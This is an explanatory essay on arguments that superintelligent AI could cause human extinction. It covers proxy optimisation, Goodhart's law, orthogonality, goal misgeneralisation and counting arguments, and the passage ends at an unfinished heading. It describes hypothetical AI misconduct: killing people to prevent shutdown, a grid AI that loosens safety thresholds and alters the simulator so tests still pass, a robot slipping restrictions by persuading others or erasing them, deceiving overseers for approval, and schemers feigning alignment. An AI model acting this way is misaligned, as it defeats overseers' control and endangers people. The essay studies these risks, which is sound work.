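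Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version of the argument with explicit premises. Bensinger calls it his own attempt, which his colleagues might not endorse, and says that people who expect disaster really do so because of many separate observations. The argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans.

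Bensinger argues that without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will not value human survival for its own sake. Those that understand their situation will then want to kill everyone if they can, because people use resources and might get in the way. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make some of these systems powerful enough to do it. His other two premises are that the breakthroughs very probably won't come in time and that all this together makes extinction very likely.

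| Premise | MIRI | Carlsmith | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds it | Argues that AI will pass human ability | Argues that it will be feasible and tempting | Takes the invention of STEM-level AGI for granted |
| It pursues goals persistently | Argues for this separately | Makes planning part of the definition | Argues for this in support of another premise |
| Its goals give people too little weight | Argues that it will have the wrong goals | Assumes only goals that lead to unintended power-seeking | Argues that it won't value human survival |
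| It needs resources and freedom | Argues for this | Has a premise about seeking power | Argues for this in support of another premise |
| It can overpower humanity | Argues for this | Has a premise about disempowerment | Has a premise about early capabilities |
| Nobody survives | Gives several causes of death | Does not claim this | Includes it in what the AI will want |
| Nobody solves the problem in time | Assumes roughly current methods | Spreads this over several premises | Has a separate premise |

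All three versions involve an AI that plans, has goals its developers didn't intend, would benefit from having power, and can win a conflict with humanity. They differ most on whether humanity would survive. Bensinger and MIRI argue directly for extinction, whereas Carlsmith's argument leads to extinction only if the reader adds a premise.

The six-step chain takes the bottom row of the table for granted, so that row is easy to miss. People may see the danger and act, either by learning to align AI or by not building it. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, from the research project AI Impacts, assumes that nobody takes further special action against the risk. The argument describes what would happen without such action to help people decide whether to take it, and AI Impacts doesn't present the assumption as a forecast.

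The premise about resources also has to be stronger than the claim that power would be useful to an AI. The argument needs an AI that would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Bensinger agrees that the ordinary claim of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones, is too weak by itself. His argument requires that a wide variety of goals favour killing everyone when the opportunity arises.

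### From power to catastrophe

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) separates several reasons why an AI with power over everyone could be catastrophic. Losing control could itself be the disaster, even if the AI then treated people well. The AI's final goal could be deadly, as in the example of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Or the AI could kill or enslave people as a means to its goal, so that they could never threaten its power.

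Suppose an AI wants only to prove theorems on one large computer in a desert. It could do that and leave nearly the whole Earth to people, but it might still kill them if it expected them to switch the computer off. The paperclip maximiser might take control peacefully, by making itself indispensable, and kill people years later when it needed their land.

The theorem prover has the most reason to kill people early on, while they can still interfere with it, and less once they are helpless. The paperclip maximiser has a reason to kill them for as long as they occupy anything it can use. MIRI's argument uses both kinds of reason, while Carlsmith's needs only the loss of control.

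### Removing one premise at a time

If nobody builds a superintelligence, less capable AI can still do a great deal of harm, and people might gradually lose influence as it takes over their work. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI about as clever as a moderate human genius could defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and never need rest.

A superintelligence might also lack persistent goals. It could answer a question and then do nothing until someone asked another. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which are useful and have some goals but don't pursue them zealously. A superintelligence like that would have no reason of its own to seize power. The remaining danger would come from its users, who could ask it how to make weapons or dominate their rivals.

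Whether humanity goes extinct depends largely on how far the AI falls short of caring about people properly. If it gives their survival a little weight, it may still take over the world for its other goals, but then leave people alive because doing so takes few of its resources. Humanity would be disempowered but not extinct. Machines took over most of the work horses did, but Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that some horses are still around because people like having them.

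Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cared a little about humans would treat them so well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI that edits people to suit its own tastes, or one that governs them for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. They don't expect AIs to care even that much, but such futures would be existential catastrophes even though people survived.

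A misaligned superintelligence could be nearly harmless if its goals required neither resources nor freedom. For example, one whose only goal was to make a single paperclip could make it and let people switch it off. A superintelligence with such limited needs would cause extinction only if its goal was deadly in itself and achievable with few resources, such as releasing an engineered virus. That goal would be hostile, whereas the standard argument requires only a goal that is indifferent to people.

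An AI might try to overpower humanity and fail. Carlsmith describes increasingly serious incidents in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, and people contain them, then respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. He also considers a stalemate in which people can't remove the AI and have to share power with it. AI Impacts observes that the extinction argument seems to apply to corporations too, and asks why they are not an existential risk. One reason is that corporations depend on people's cooperation.

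Without the premise that nobody survives, the argument concludes only that humanity permanently loses control, which is where Carlsmith's argument ends. AI Impacts likewise concludes only that the future would be *as bad as* extinction. Thorstad notes that some philosophers might not consider even a future without humans a catastrophe, for instance if wiser beings replaced humanity. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly, before an AI can force it on them.

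## What happens to whatever a goal leaves out when it is pursued to the extreme?

The extinction argument rests partly on the claim that if an AI pursues a goal hard enough, anything people care about that the goal leaves out will disappear, as conversation did from the French lessons. With AI in mind, researchers have proved more generally that a small omission can cause a very large loss, but only under certain assumptions about what people value, how hard the AI pursues its goal, and whether anyone can change that goal.

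### A shared budget

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because that included his food. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this kind of mistake mathematically. In the model, a person values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Physical limits act as a shared budget, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

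They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't show that the person ends up worse off, since the minimum might be harmless or the gains elsewhere might make up for it. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the person is bound to lose. Pick any level of value *u*, however low. The robot will eventually push the world below *u* if two conditions hold:

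- The states that are both physically possible and worth at least *u* form a *compact* set. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than *u*.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the score further by taking a little more from the omitted attribute. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that keeps raising its score will end up in states worth less than *u*, whatever route it takes.

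Compactness fails if people will always trade one good for another at a fixed rate and physical limits let the robot convert one into the other at a fixed rate, because enough of one good can then make up for any loss of the other. It can hold if each additional unit of a good matters less to people than the last or uses up more of the shared budget.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

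### An island with twelve units of land

Suppose an island has twelve units of land to divide between factories (*A*), housing (*B*) and farms (*C*), so that *A* + *B* + *C* is at most 12. An AI divides the land to maximize √*A* + √*B*. Farms don't appear in this objective, so the AI gives them no land. Each additional unit of factories or housing adds less than the one before, so the AI splits the land evenly between them, with six units each.

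How bad this is depends on what the islanders value, and the table shows three possibilities. The first row is the best division for the islanders under all three. The remaining rows follow an AI that starts with half the island unused.

| *A*, *B*, *C* | AI's score, √*A* + √*B* | Value if it is *A* × *B* × *C* | Value if it is √*A* + √*B* + √*C* | Value if it is *A* + *B* + *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
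| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 64 | 6.00 | 12 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.83 | 8 | 4.24 | 6 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 50 | 5.89 | 12 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 30.25 | 5.69 | 12 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 0 | 4.90 | 12 |

If the islanders can't import food, farms are indispensable and the product *A* × *B* × *C* is a reasonable measure of value, which falls from a possible 64 to 0. If farms are merely pleasant to have, the sum of their square roots, √*A* + √*B* + √*C*, fits better, and value falls only from 6 to about 4.9. If the islanders would swap any kind of land for any other at a fixed rate, they lose nothing. The AI does the same thing in all three cases, so the damage depends on whether what it leaves out is indispensable.

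The islanders would also have reason to be pleased at first, because the product rises from 8 to 50 while the AI is using only spare land. The AI starts taking farms only when the spare land runs out. Converting the last unit of farmland raises the AI's score by about 4 per cent and removes all the remaining value. Good results from a weak or half-finished optimiser are therefore poor evidence about what a thorough one would do.

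The extinction argument is about things like breathable air, food and a tolerable temperature, and the product is clearly the better model for these. A goal that left out music would harm people much less than one that left out oxygen.

### Goals that mention everything

Perhaps developers could avoid the problem by leaving nothing out. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that they consider only proxies that leave something out. A proxy might include everything people care about and still be a simplified version of their values.

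Cross and colleagues show that a proxy that includes everything people care about can still fail if it strikes the wrong balance. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may still score highest on its own objective by serving as many terrible meals as possible. More generally, they prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some objective that values every attribute ranks that state highest. If one of these states would be a disaster for people, an AI could care about everything people care about and still aim for that disaster.

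Whether an AI with a slight concern for people would leave them anything may depend on the form of that concern as well as its strength. Suppose the island AI's objective is √*A* + √*B* + 0.1√*C*, which gives farms a little weight. It now leaves about 0.06 units of farmland, and the product is about 2 instead of 0. If the farm term is 0.1*C* instead, the AI leaves no farmland, because each unit would add only 0.1 to its score, while even the last bit of factory land adds about 0.2 per unit. With the square root, the first bit of farmland adds far more to the score than later bits, so the AI keeps some.

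Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile", meaning that intense optimisation for a slightly altered version of it would produce a world people would find nearly worthless. Cross and colleagues examine how close to the original a proxy must be to rule this out. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches and can put the junction in four states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at 0. An AI that agreed about the first three but valued the collision at 1 would cause the collision every time. They prove that if the world can vary continuously, no test of average agreement is strict enough to rule out such failures, because an objective can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state.

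These proofs show that dangerous objectives exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues built the spike by hand, and they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to suit people well. The spike is still a useful warning about testing, because an AI in ordinary situations may never come near it, while a powerful optimiser searches for the places where its objective is highest.

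### Large errors in a good measure

A measure can also differ from the true goal by a random error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. What happens to *G* as someone selects more strictly for a high *M* depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how often very large errors occur.

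Suppose a school hires tutors by their former pupils' test scores, and each score reflects the tutor's skill plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that the highest scorers are still good teachers, and stricter selection keeps helping. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, and there is a limit to how good a tutor can be, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this second case the weak form of Goodhart's law.

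The *strong* form can occur when errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors rare but still frequent enough to matter. For example, a few tutors might have leaked the answers. As the school becomes stricter, it first hires skilled teachers and then, at the very top of the list, mostly cheats. Which case applies also depends on the goal. If brilliant teachers are more common than enormous errors, hiring the highest scorer works very well.

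In the basic model, "harmful" means that the school loses what it had gained from milder selection and does about as well as if it had hired at random. This is because errors are independent of skill, so the cheats are average at teaching. The school would do far worse only if errors were largest where the true goal is least achieved, as when the least competent tutors are the most likely to cheat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected value of *G* falls without limit even though the errors average zero at every level of *G*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

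El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective it is safe to be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than about the top 49 per cent of options can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and choosing safely from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. A superintelligence choosing one plan out of billions would be much more selective than that.

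El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive it is. Across 100,000 possible settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The setting that scored best on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive, since they chose its details. It does show how thick tails could arise in practice, because the system changes the people whose preferences it is meant to satisfy.

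### How much would developers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes. Such objectives let a developer reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they are risky because the AI may reach a high-scoring outcome in a way nobody considered. An AI trained to imitate people has an objective that scores its actions directly.

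On one account, an AI would need a great deal of competence to cause a catastrophe. An *uninformed policy* is a way of behaving that contains no information about the world or about what people want. A robot with an untrained neural network for a brain would have one, and it would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world with nearly all its value. An *uninformed reward* is a goal that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised one would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably look nothing like a place where people could live.

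The same three researchers propose a scale for such losses in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). It runs from the value the world would have if nobody deployed the AI down to the value of a world unrelated to what people want. In a simple example with a grid of squares, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an AI that left a value of 3.9 would be halfway to the bottom. A robot that broke a vase would barely lower the value. As an example of the bottom, they suggest a city in the game Minecraft whose blocks have been scattered at random. A malicious agent could do worse, for instance by building giant spiders for a player who is terrified of them, so the scale suits indifferent AIs better than hostile ones. It also doesn't measure deaths, and people could survive a loss close to the bottom.

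Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. *D* compares the lowest acceptable value with the value a capable agent would typically produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as the latter approaches zero. The division by *p* reflects the need for backup plans. The developer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to identify a great many of them.

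Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and pursuing an arbitrary goal typically yields 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. But if pursuing an arbitrary goal yields only 2 to the power of −1,000,000, the minimum rises to about 60 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is sound, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether it makes safe objectives impractical.

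The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are far more regular than that: anyone who knows that a family doesn't want to burn to death can infer that it doesn't want to drown. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. They argue that grouping may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. Still, an AI trained on human writing can generalise much further than either version allows. The theorem is therefore more convincing for outcomes unlike anything people have experienced than for familiar ones such as fires and floods.

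In one hypothetical example, an AI runs the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to keep power cuts rare and pass safety simulations. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger a shutdown and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A developer who foresaw this could forbid it, but could not list every similar possibility.

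Limiting the AI's capabilities can restore safety. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for straying from harmless, uninformed behaviour. If the penalty is overwhelming, the AI is useless, and if it is negligible, the AI maximises its flawed objective. They prove that, however little information the developer can supply, some combination of objective and penalty strength leaves people better off than with no AI, provided some of the harmless behaviours turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. However, the theorem shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to allow a little more capability each year.

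### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

A theorem about lost value is not yet a theorem about death. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give a name to the stronger claim that almost any goal would cause human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They call it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine has four steps:

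- **A1.** People can't specify their values perfectly, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" in physical terms.
- **A2.** An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- **A3.** Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The agent might also kill people early on to stop them from objecting.
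- **A4.** Restrictions on the agent's actions would not prevent this, because a sufficiently powerful agent could get round them.

One of their illustrations is an AI that tries to maximise the number of smiling humans and finds that microscopic pictures of smiling humans also count. The pictures would be harmless in themselves, but making as many as possible could mean taking the Earth apart. To illustrate A4, they imagine a robot whose owners told it to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody outside to act for it, build a second robot that the order doesn't cover, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method that depends on something its owners don't know.

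The argument is weakest in the step from A1 to A3. A1 establishes that a goal will be imperfect, but extinction requires an imperfection that concerns survival. An AI might have a goal that protects human life quite well but leaves out freedom. By the reasoning of Theorem 1, people would then stay alive while their freedom fell to its minimum, which would be disempowerment without extinction. The argument is stronger for goals that have nothing to do with people, such as making paperclips.

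Kovarik and colleagues also stress that the law concerns an agent with unlimited power to optimise, which may never exist. The law doesn't specify how much optimisation would be dangerous, so someone could accept it and still think no real AI will come close to that point.

Could a mathematical model settle the matter? They compare the problem to an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If the reason for expecting a miss is that the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't test it. In the same way, a model that could test the four steps would need several features:

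- Human concepts would have to be built from simpler parts. A model in which the AI has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" assumes away the difficulty in A1.
- The AI would have to be able to dismantle nearly everything.
- Some outcomes would have to represent human extinction.
- The AI would need at least one realistic way round restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using facts its designers didn't know.

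The island fails this test because "farms" is just a number in it, and the AI can only move land from one use to another. A model with all the features would probably be too complicated to solve. The real world has them all, but experiments there might require building the AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk could be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. They say researchers might still learn something by studying parts of the argument separately, and the theorems in this section are best understood as studies of that kind. Being hard to test doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, and it gives people on either side reason to be less confident.

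### If resources aren't shared, or the AI doesn't maximise

The results about omitted attributes depend on competition for resources. Suppose that four units of the island are marsh, which is good only for farming. The AI would divide the other eight units between factories and housing and leave the marsh alone. The islanders would have four units each of factories, housing and farms, the best possible result, even though the AI's goal omitted farms. An AI would also preserve an omitted thing that it still needed, such as farms if the factories could not run without farm workers. Theorem 1 excludes both cases by assuming that the robot can turn any reduction in one attribute into a gain in another. This assumption is plausible for a sufficiently ambitious goal, because people are made of ordinary matter and live on land, water and sunlight that have many other uses. An AI with a modest goal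 might never compete with people for these resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must leave every omitted attribute as it found it. Starting from 2, 2 and 2, it would use the idle land to reach 5, 5 and 2 and then stop, raising the product from 8 to 50. In their model, any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement under this constraint. The difficulty is that the developer has to protect many things they failed to list in the first place. Researchers have tried to penalise an AI for changing the world in general, but it is hard to do this without also penalising useful work.

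Another possibility is *satisficing*, which means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. If the island's AI needed a score of only 4, it could stop at 4, 4 and 4. But 6, 6 and 0 also scores at least 4, and nothing in the objective favours one over the other, so the AI would no longer have a reason to take everything but might still do so. Even an AI asked to make only a hundred paperclips might make thousands more, and build machines to count them, if it were trying to be as sure as possible that it had reached a hundred. To avoid this, the target would also have to specify how much confidence is good enough.

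Cross and colleagues recommend work on *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from some top fraction of possible actions, such as the best 1 per cent, instead of taking the best one it can find. Suppose one in every million actions it might ordinarily consider would be catastrophic. Even if all of these were in the top 1 per cent, the chance of picking one would be only one in 10,000, whereas a maximiser might choose one every time. But over 10,000 independent choices at that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. The method also depends on starting from a range of actions in which catastrophic ones are rare, such as the things people normally do.

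Training an AI to imitate people avoids objectives that score only outcomes. An AI that copied how a careful engineer runs an electricity grid would have no reason to loosen the safety thresholds unless engineers did so. But as Marklund and colleagues point out, much of the hope for superintelligence is that it will do things people don't know how to do, and nobody can demonstrate those. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to add training that rewards results. These models don't address whether a system trained in this mixed way would end up pursuing a fixed goal.

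### If people can change the goal

The most important assumption may be that the objective never changes. In practice, developers revise their systems constantly. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, disaster is no longer guaranteed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend building each new proxy from whichever attributes matter most at the time, relative to the resources they use. With factories and housing at 5, farmland at 2, and value measured by the product of the three, another unit of farmland would add 25, while another unit of factories or housing would add only 10. The islanders should therefore include farmland in the objective now, even if they had good reason to leave it out earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps like this always increase value until the attributes are so evenly balanced that no proxy is clearly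 better than the others. If the robot also leaves omitted attributes unchanged during each step, the process can reach the best possible state, which here is 4 units of each.

The proof also assumes that the person knows which attributes currently matter most. It assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, because one that destroyed a lot of farmland to gain a little housing could do serious damage before anyone reacted. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch such a robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and must not prevent them from changing its objective. Each of these assumptions is easier to satisfy with today's recommendation systems than with a superintelligence.

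Kovarik and colleagues add that a feedback system can itself become something to optimise. If people keep rewarding an AI for behaviour they approve of, the AI may in effect be maximising their approval over the long run. It could then win more approval by deceiving or manipulating them than by serving them well. Regular feedback still helps because it catches mistakes that people can see.

Revising the objective also works only for damage that people can undo. The islanders can turn a factory back into a farm if they notice the shortage in time, but once they have starved, nobody is left to change the objective.

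## Why expect a very capable AI to have goals that leave people out?

An optimiser that destroys what its goal leaves out is a danger to people only if its goal leaves them out. No major developer plans to build a superintelligence that ignores human survival, and any superintelligence would know that its developers wanted people to live. The extinction argument therefore depends on there being a reason to expect that an AI could know this and still not care.

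### The orthogonality thesis

Part of the reason is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent with that skill can work out which actions lead to which results, but the skill doesn't determine which results it prefers. A small example is the chess program Stockfish, which programmers have adapted to play antichess, where a player wins by losing all their pieces. Much the same search finds excellent moves in both games, even though their goals are opposite.

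Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a goal too complex for it to represent, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It implies that enough intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But engineers could also build a bridge that collapsed on its first day, and drivers don't worry about this because engineers don't want to build one and know how to avoid it. The extinction argument needs the stronger claim that developers, using the methods they actually have, are likely to build a superintelligence whose goals leave people out. The thesis doesn't give the probability of this, which has to be estimated from facts about how developers train AI.

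### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Some philosophers reject even the claim about possibility. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the extinction argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say a machine that outperforms people at everything needs general intelligence like theirs, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. But in their view the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal without questioning the goal. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. If it could also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, it might change its goal. If it couldn't, it would be unable to think something that people can, and so would hardly be superintelligent.

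The usual reply is that an agent can have a thought without being motivated by it. A paperclip maximiser could write a better book on ethics than any philosopher and still care only about making paperclips. When people revise their goals, they usually appeal to something else they care about, such as consistency or other people's feelings. A paperclip maximiser would judge any revision to its goal by how many paperclips it led to. Even an AI with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous, since that kind of intelligence covers science, strategy and persuasion.

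*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) answers two versions of the objection that a superintelligence would be moral. The first holds that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, which Dung thinks misreads the orthogonality thesis. The second combines moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, with moral internalism, the view that anybody who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive not to do it. If both were true, a superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts and want to act on them. Dung argues that internalism implies less than this. An AI could know exactly which acts people call wrong, and why, without judging them wrong itself. If it did judge an act wrong, it would have some motive not to do it, but a stronger desire could outweigh that motive, as often happens in people.

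The objection could still be right, because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral reasons that would motivate any rational being. But even if it is right, a superintelligence that discovered moral facts would act on them, and those facts might favour replacing humanity with happier beings.

### Two ways for training to miss

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing goals into it. They start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. They score what it does and change the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose how to score behaviour, but any goals the system ends up with are a by-product of the training.

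*Reward misspecification* means scoring an AI on the wrong thing. In the standard example, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that an AI trained to score highly would also finish the race. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

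*Goal misgeneralisation* means learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. It can happen even if the scoring is perfect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers wanted the AI to get the coin and rewarded it only for that, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It still avoided monsters and pits skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

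MIRI calls picking the right goal *outer alignment* and getting a chosen goal into the AI *inner alignment*. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, since a well-chosen goal is no use if the AI never acquires it.

Both experiments involved small systems playing games, but there is a similar ambiguity in training language models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models documents about the values they should have, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first, so the examples alone did not determine what the models learned. This is partly good news, because the documents gave developers a way to determine which values the models adopted.

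Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the view that training might not give an AI definite goals, only competing habits triggered by particular situations, so it might never pursue anything relentlessly. They reply that planning is useful for so many tasks that an AI capable of all intellectual work would have learned to do it, and an AI that plans can work out what it would gain from power. Even an AI that couldn't plan might have dangerous habits, because training keeps whatever habits work. These are good reasons to doubt that habits guarantee safety, but they don't show that the habits would make the AI indifferent to people, since some might be habits of protecting people.

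Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that successful alignment can lead to catastrophe. An AI that faithfully served a malicious owner would leave out anyone the owner wanted to exclude.

### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares's sucralose example illustrates a wider gap between what evolution selected for and what people came to want. Natural selection consistently favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. But people ended up wanting sex, status and affection, which used to go along with passing on genes, and hardly anybody wants genetic fitness as such. Once people had contraception, many chose to have sex but few or no children. MIRI infers that training an AI on a simple, exact target is not enough to make it pursue that target, because training tends to instil substitute goals that diverge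 from the target as the system grows more capable. It grants that AI training is much less random than evolution, but thinks that both settle on simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them.

The comparison has several weaknesses, including that evolution can't look ahead or intervene. Modern contraception spread within a few generations, too quickly for natural selection to respond, but a developer who notices an AI doing something similar can retrain it the following week.

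The AI researcher Quintin Pope has objected that evolution and AI training shape different things. Evolution selects genes, which build a brain with certain basic rewards, and each person then acquires values by learning over a lifetime. AI training directly adjusts the connections that produce behaviour, so it is more like a person's lifetime learning than like evolution. This comparison is more hopeful, because most children grow up caring about other people.

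Evolution also had no way to make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. But a language model has a detailed concept of human welfare before its developers begin to shape its behaviour, so they can try to make human welfare its goal.

Finally, evolution did not fail completely, since most people still want children and there are more than eight billion of us. Defenders of the comparison can answer that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half of the world's countries, and that this happened just as people gained the technology to satisfy their own desires. They fear the same pattern in AI. Still, evolution is only one case, and it is rather unlike AI training. It shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but we can't infer from it how often this happens or how large the gap will be when somebody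 is trying to close it.

### Counting possible goals

MIRI also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life. Not knowing which goal it will have therefore shouldn't reassure us. In the same way, someone who knows only that each lottery ticket wins or loses shouldn't conclude that the chance of winning is 50 per cent.

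This argument works only if training is something like a random draw. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) showed that the same reasoning gives absurd results elsewhere. They were mainly attacking the claim that training would produce *schemers*, AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals in order to gain power later, but their objection applies more generally.

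Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it 100 new ones. There are 2 to the power of 100 ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with what it learned on the old ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 trillion of these get at least 90 of the new photographs right. If every labelling were equally likely, we should expect the network to do no better than guessing. But networks routinely get more than 90 per cent right, because training makes some labellings more likely than others.

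Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible bad goals is poor evidence that an AI will end up with one. Defenders of counting arguments replied that one should count the possible settings of the network's parameters, not its possible behaviours, which gives more weight to simple solutions. That seems a better way to put the question, but which side it favours depends on whether "care about people" is simple for a particular network to learn. For the AI playing CoinRun, "go right" was evidently simpler than "get the coin". A network that has read millions of books by and about people may learn to care about them much more easily than one starting from nothing.

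Developers can check how a network labels new photographs before they rely on it, but they can't check what a superintelligence would do with the power to defeat them unless they give it that power.

### What language models already understand

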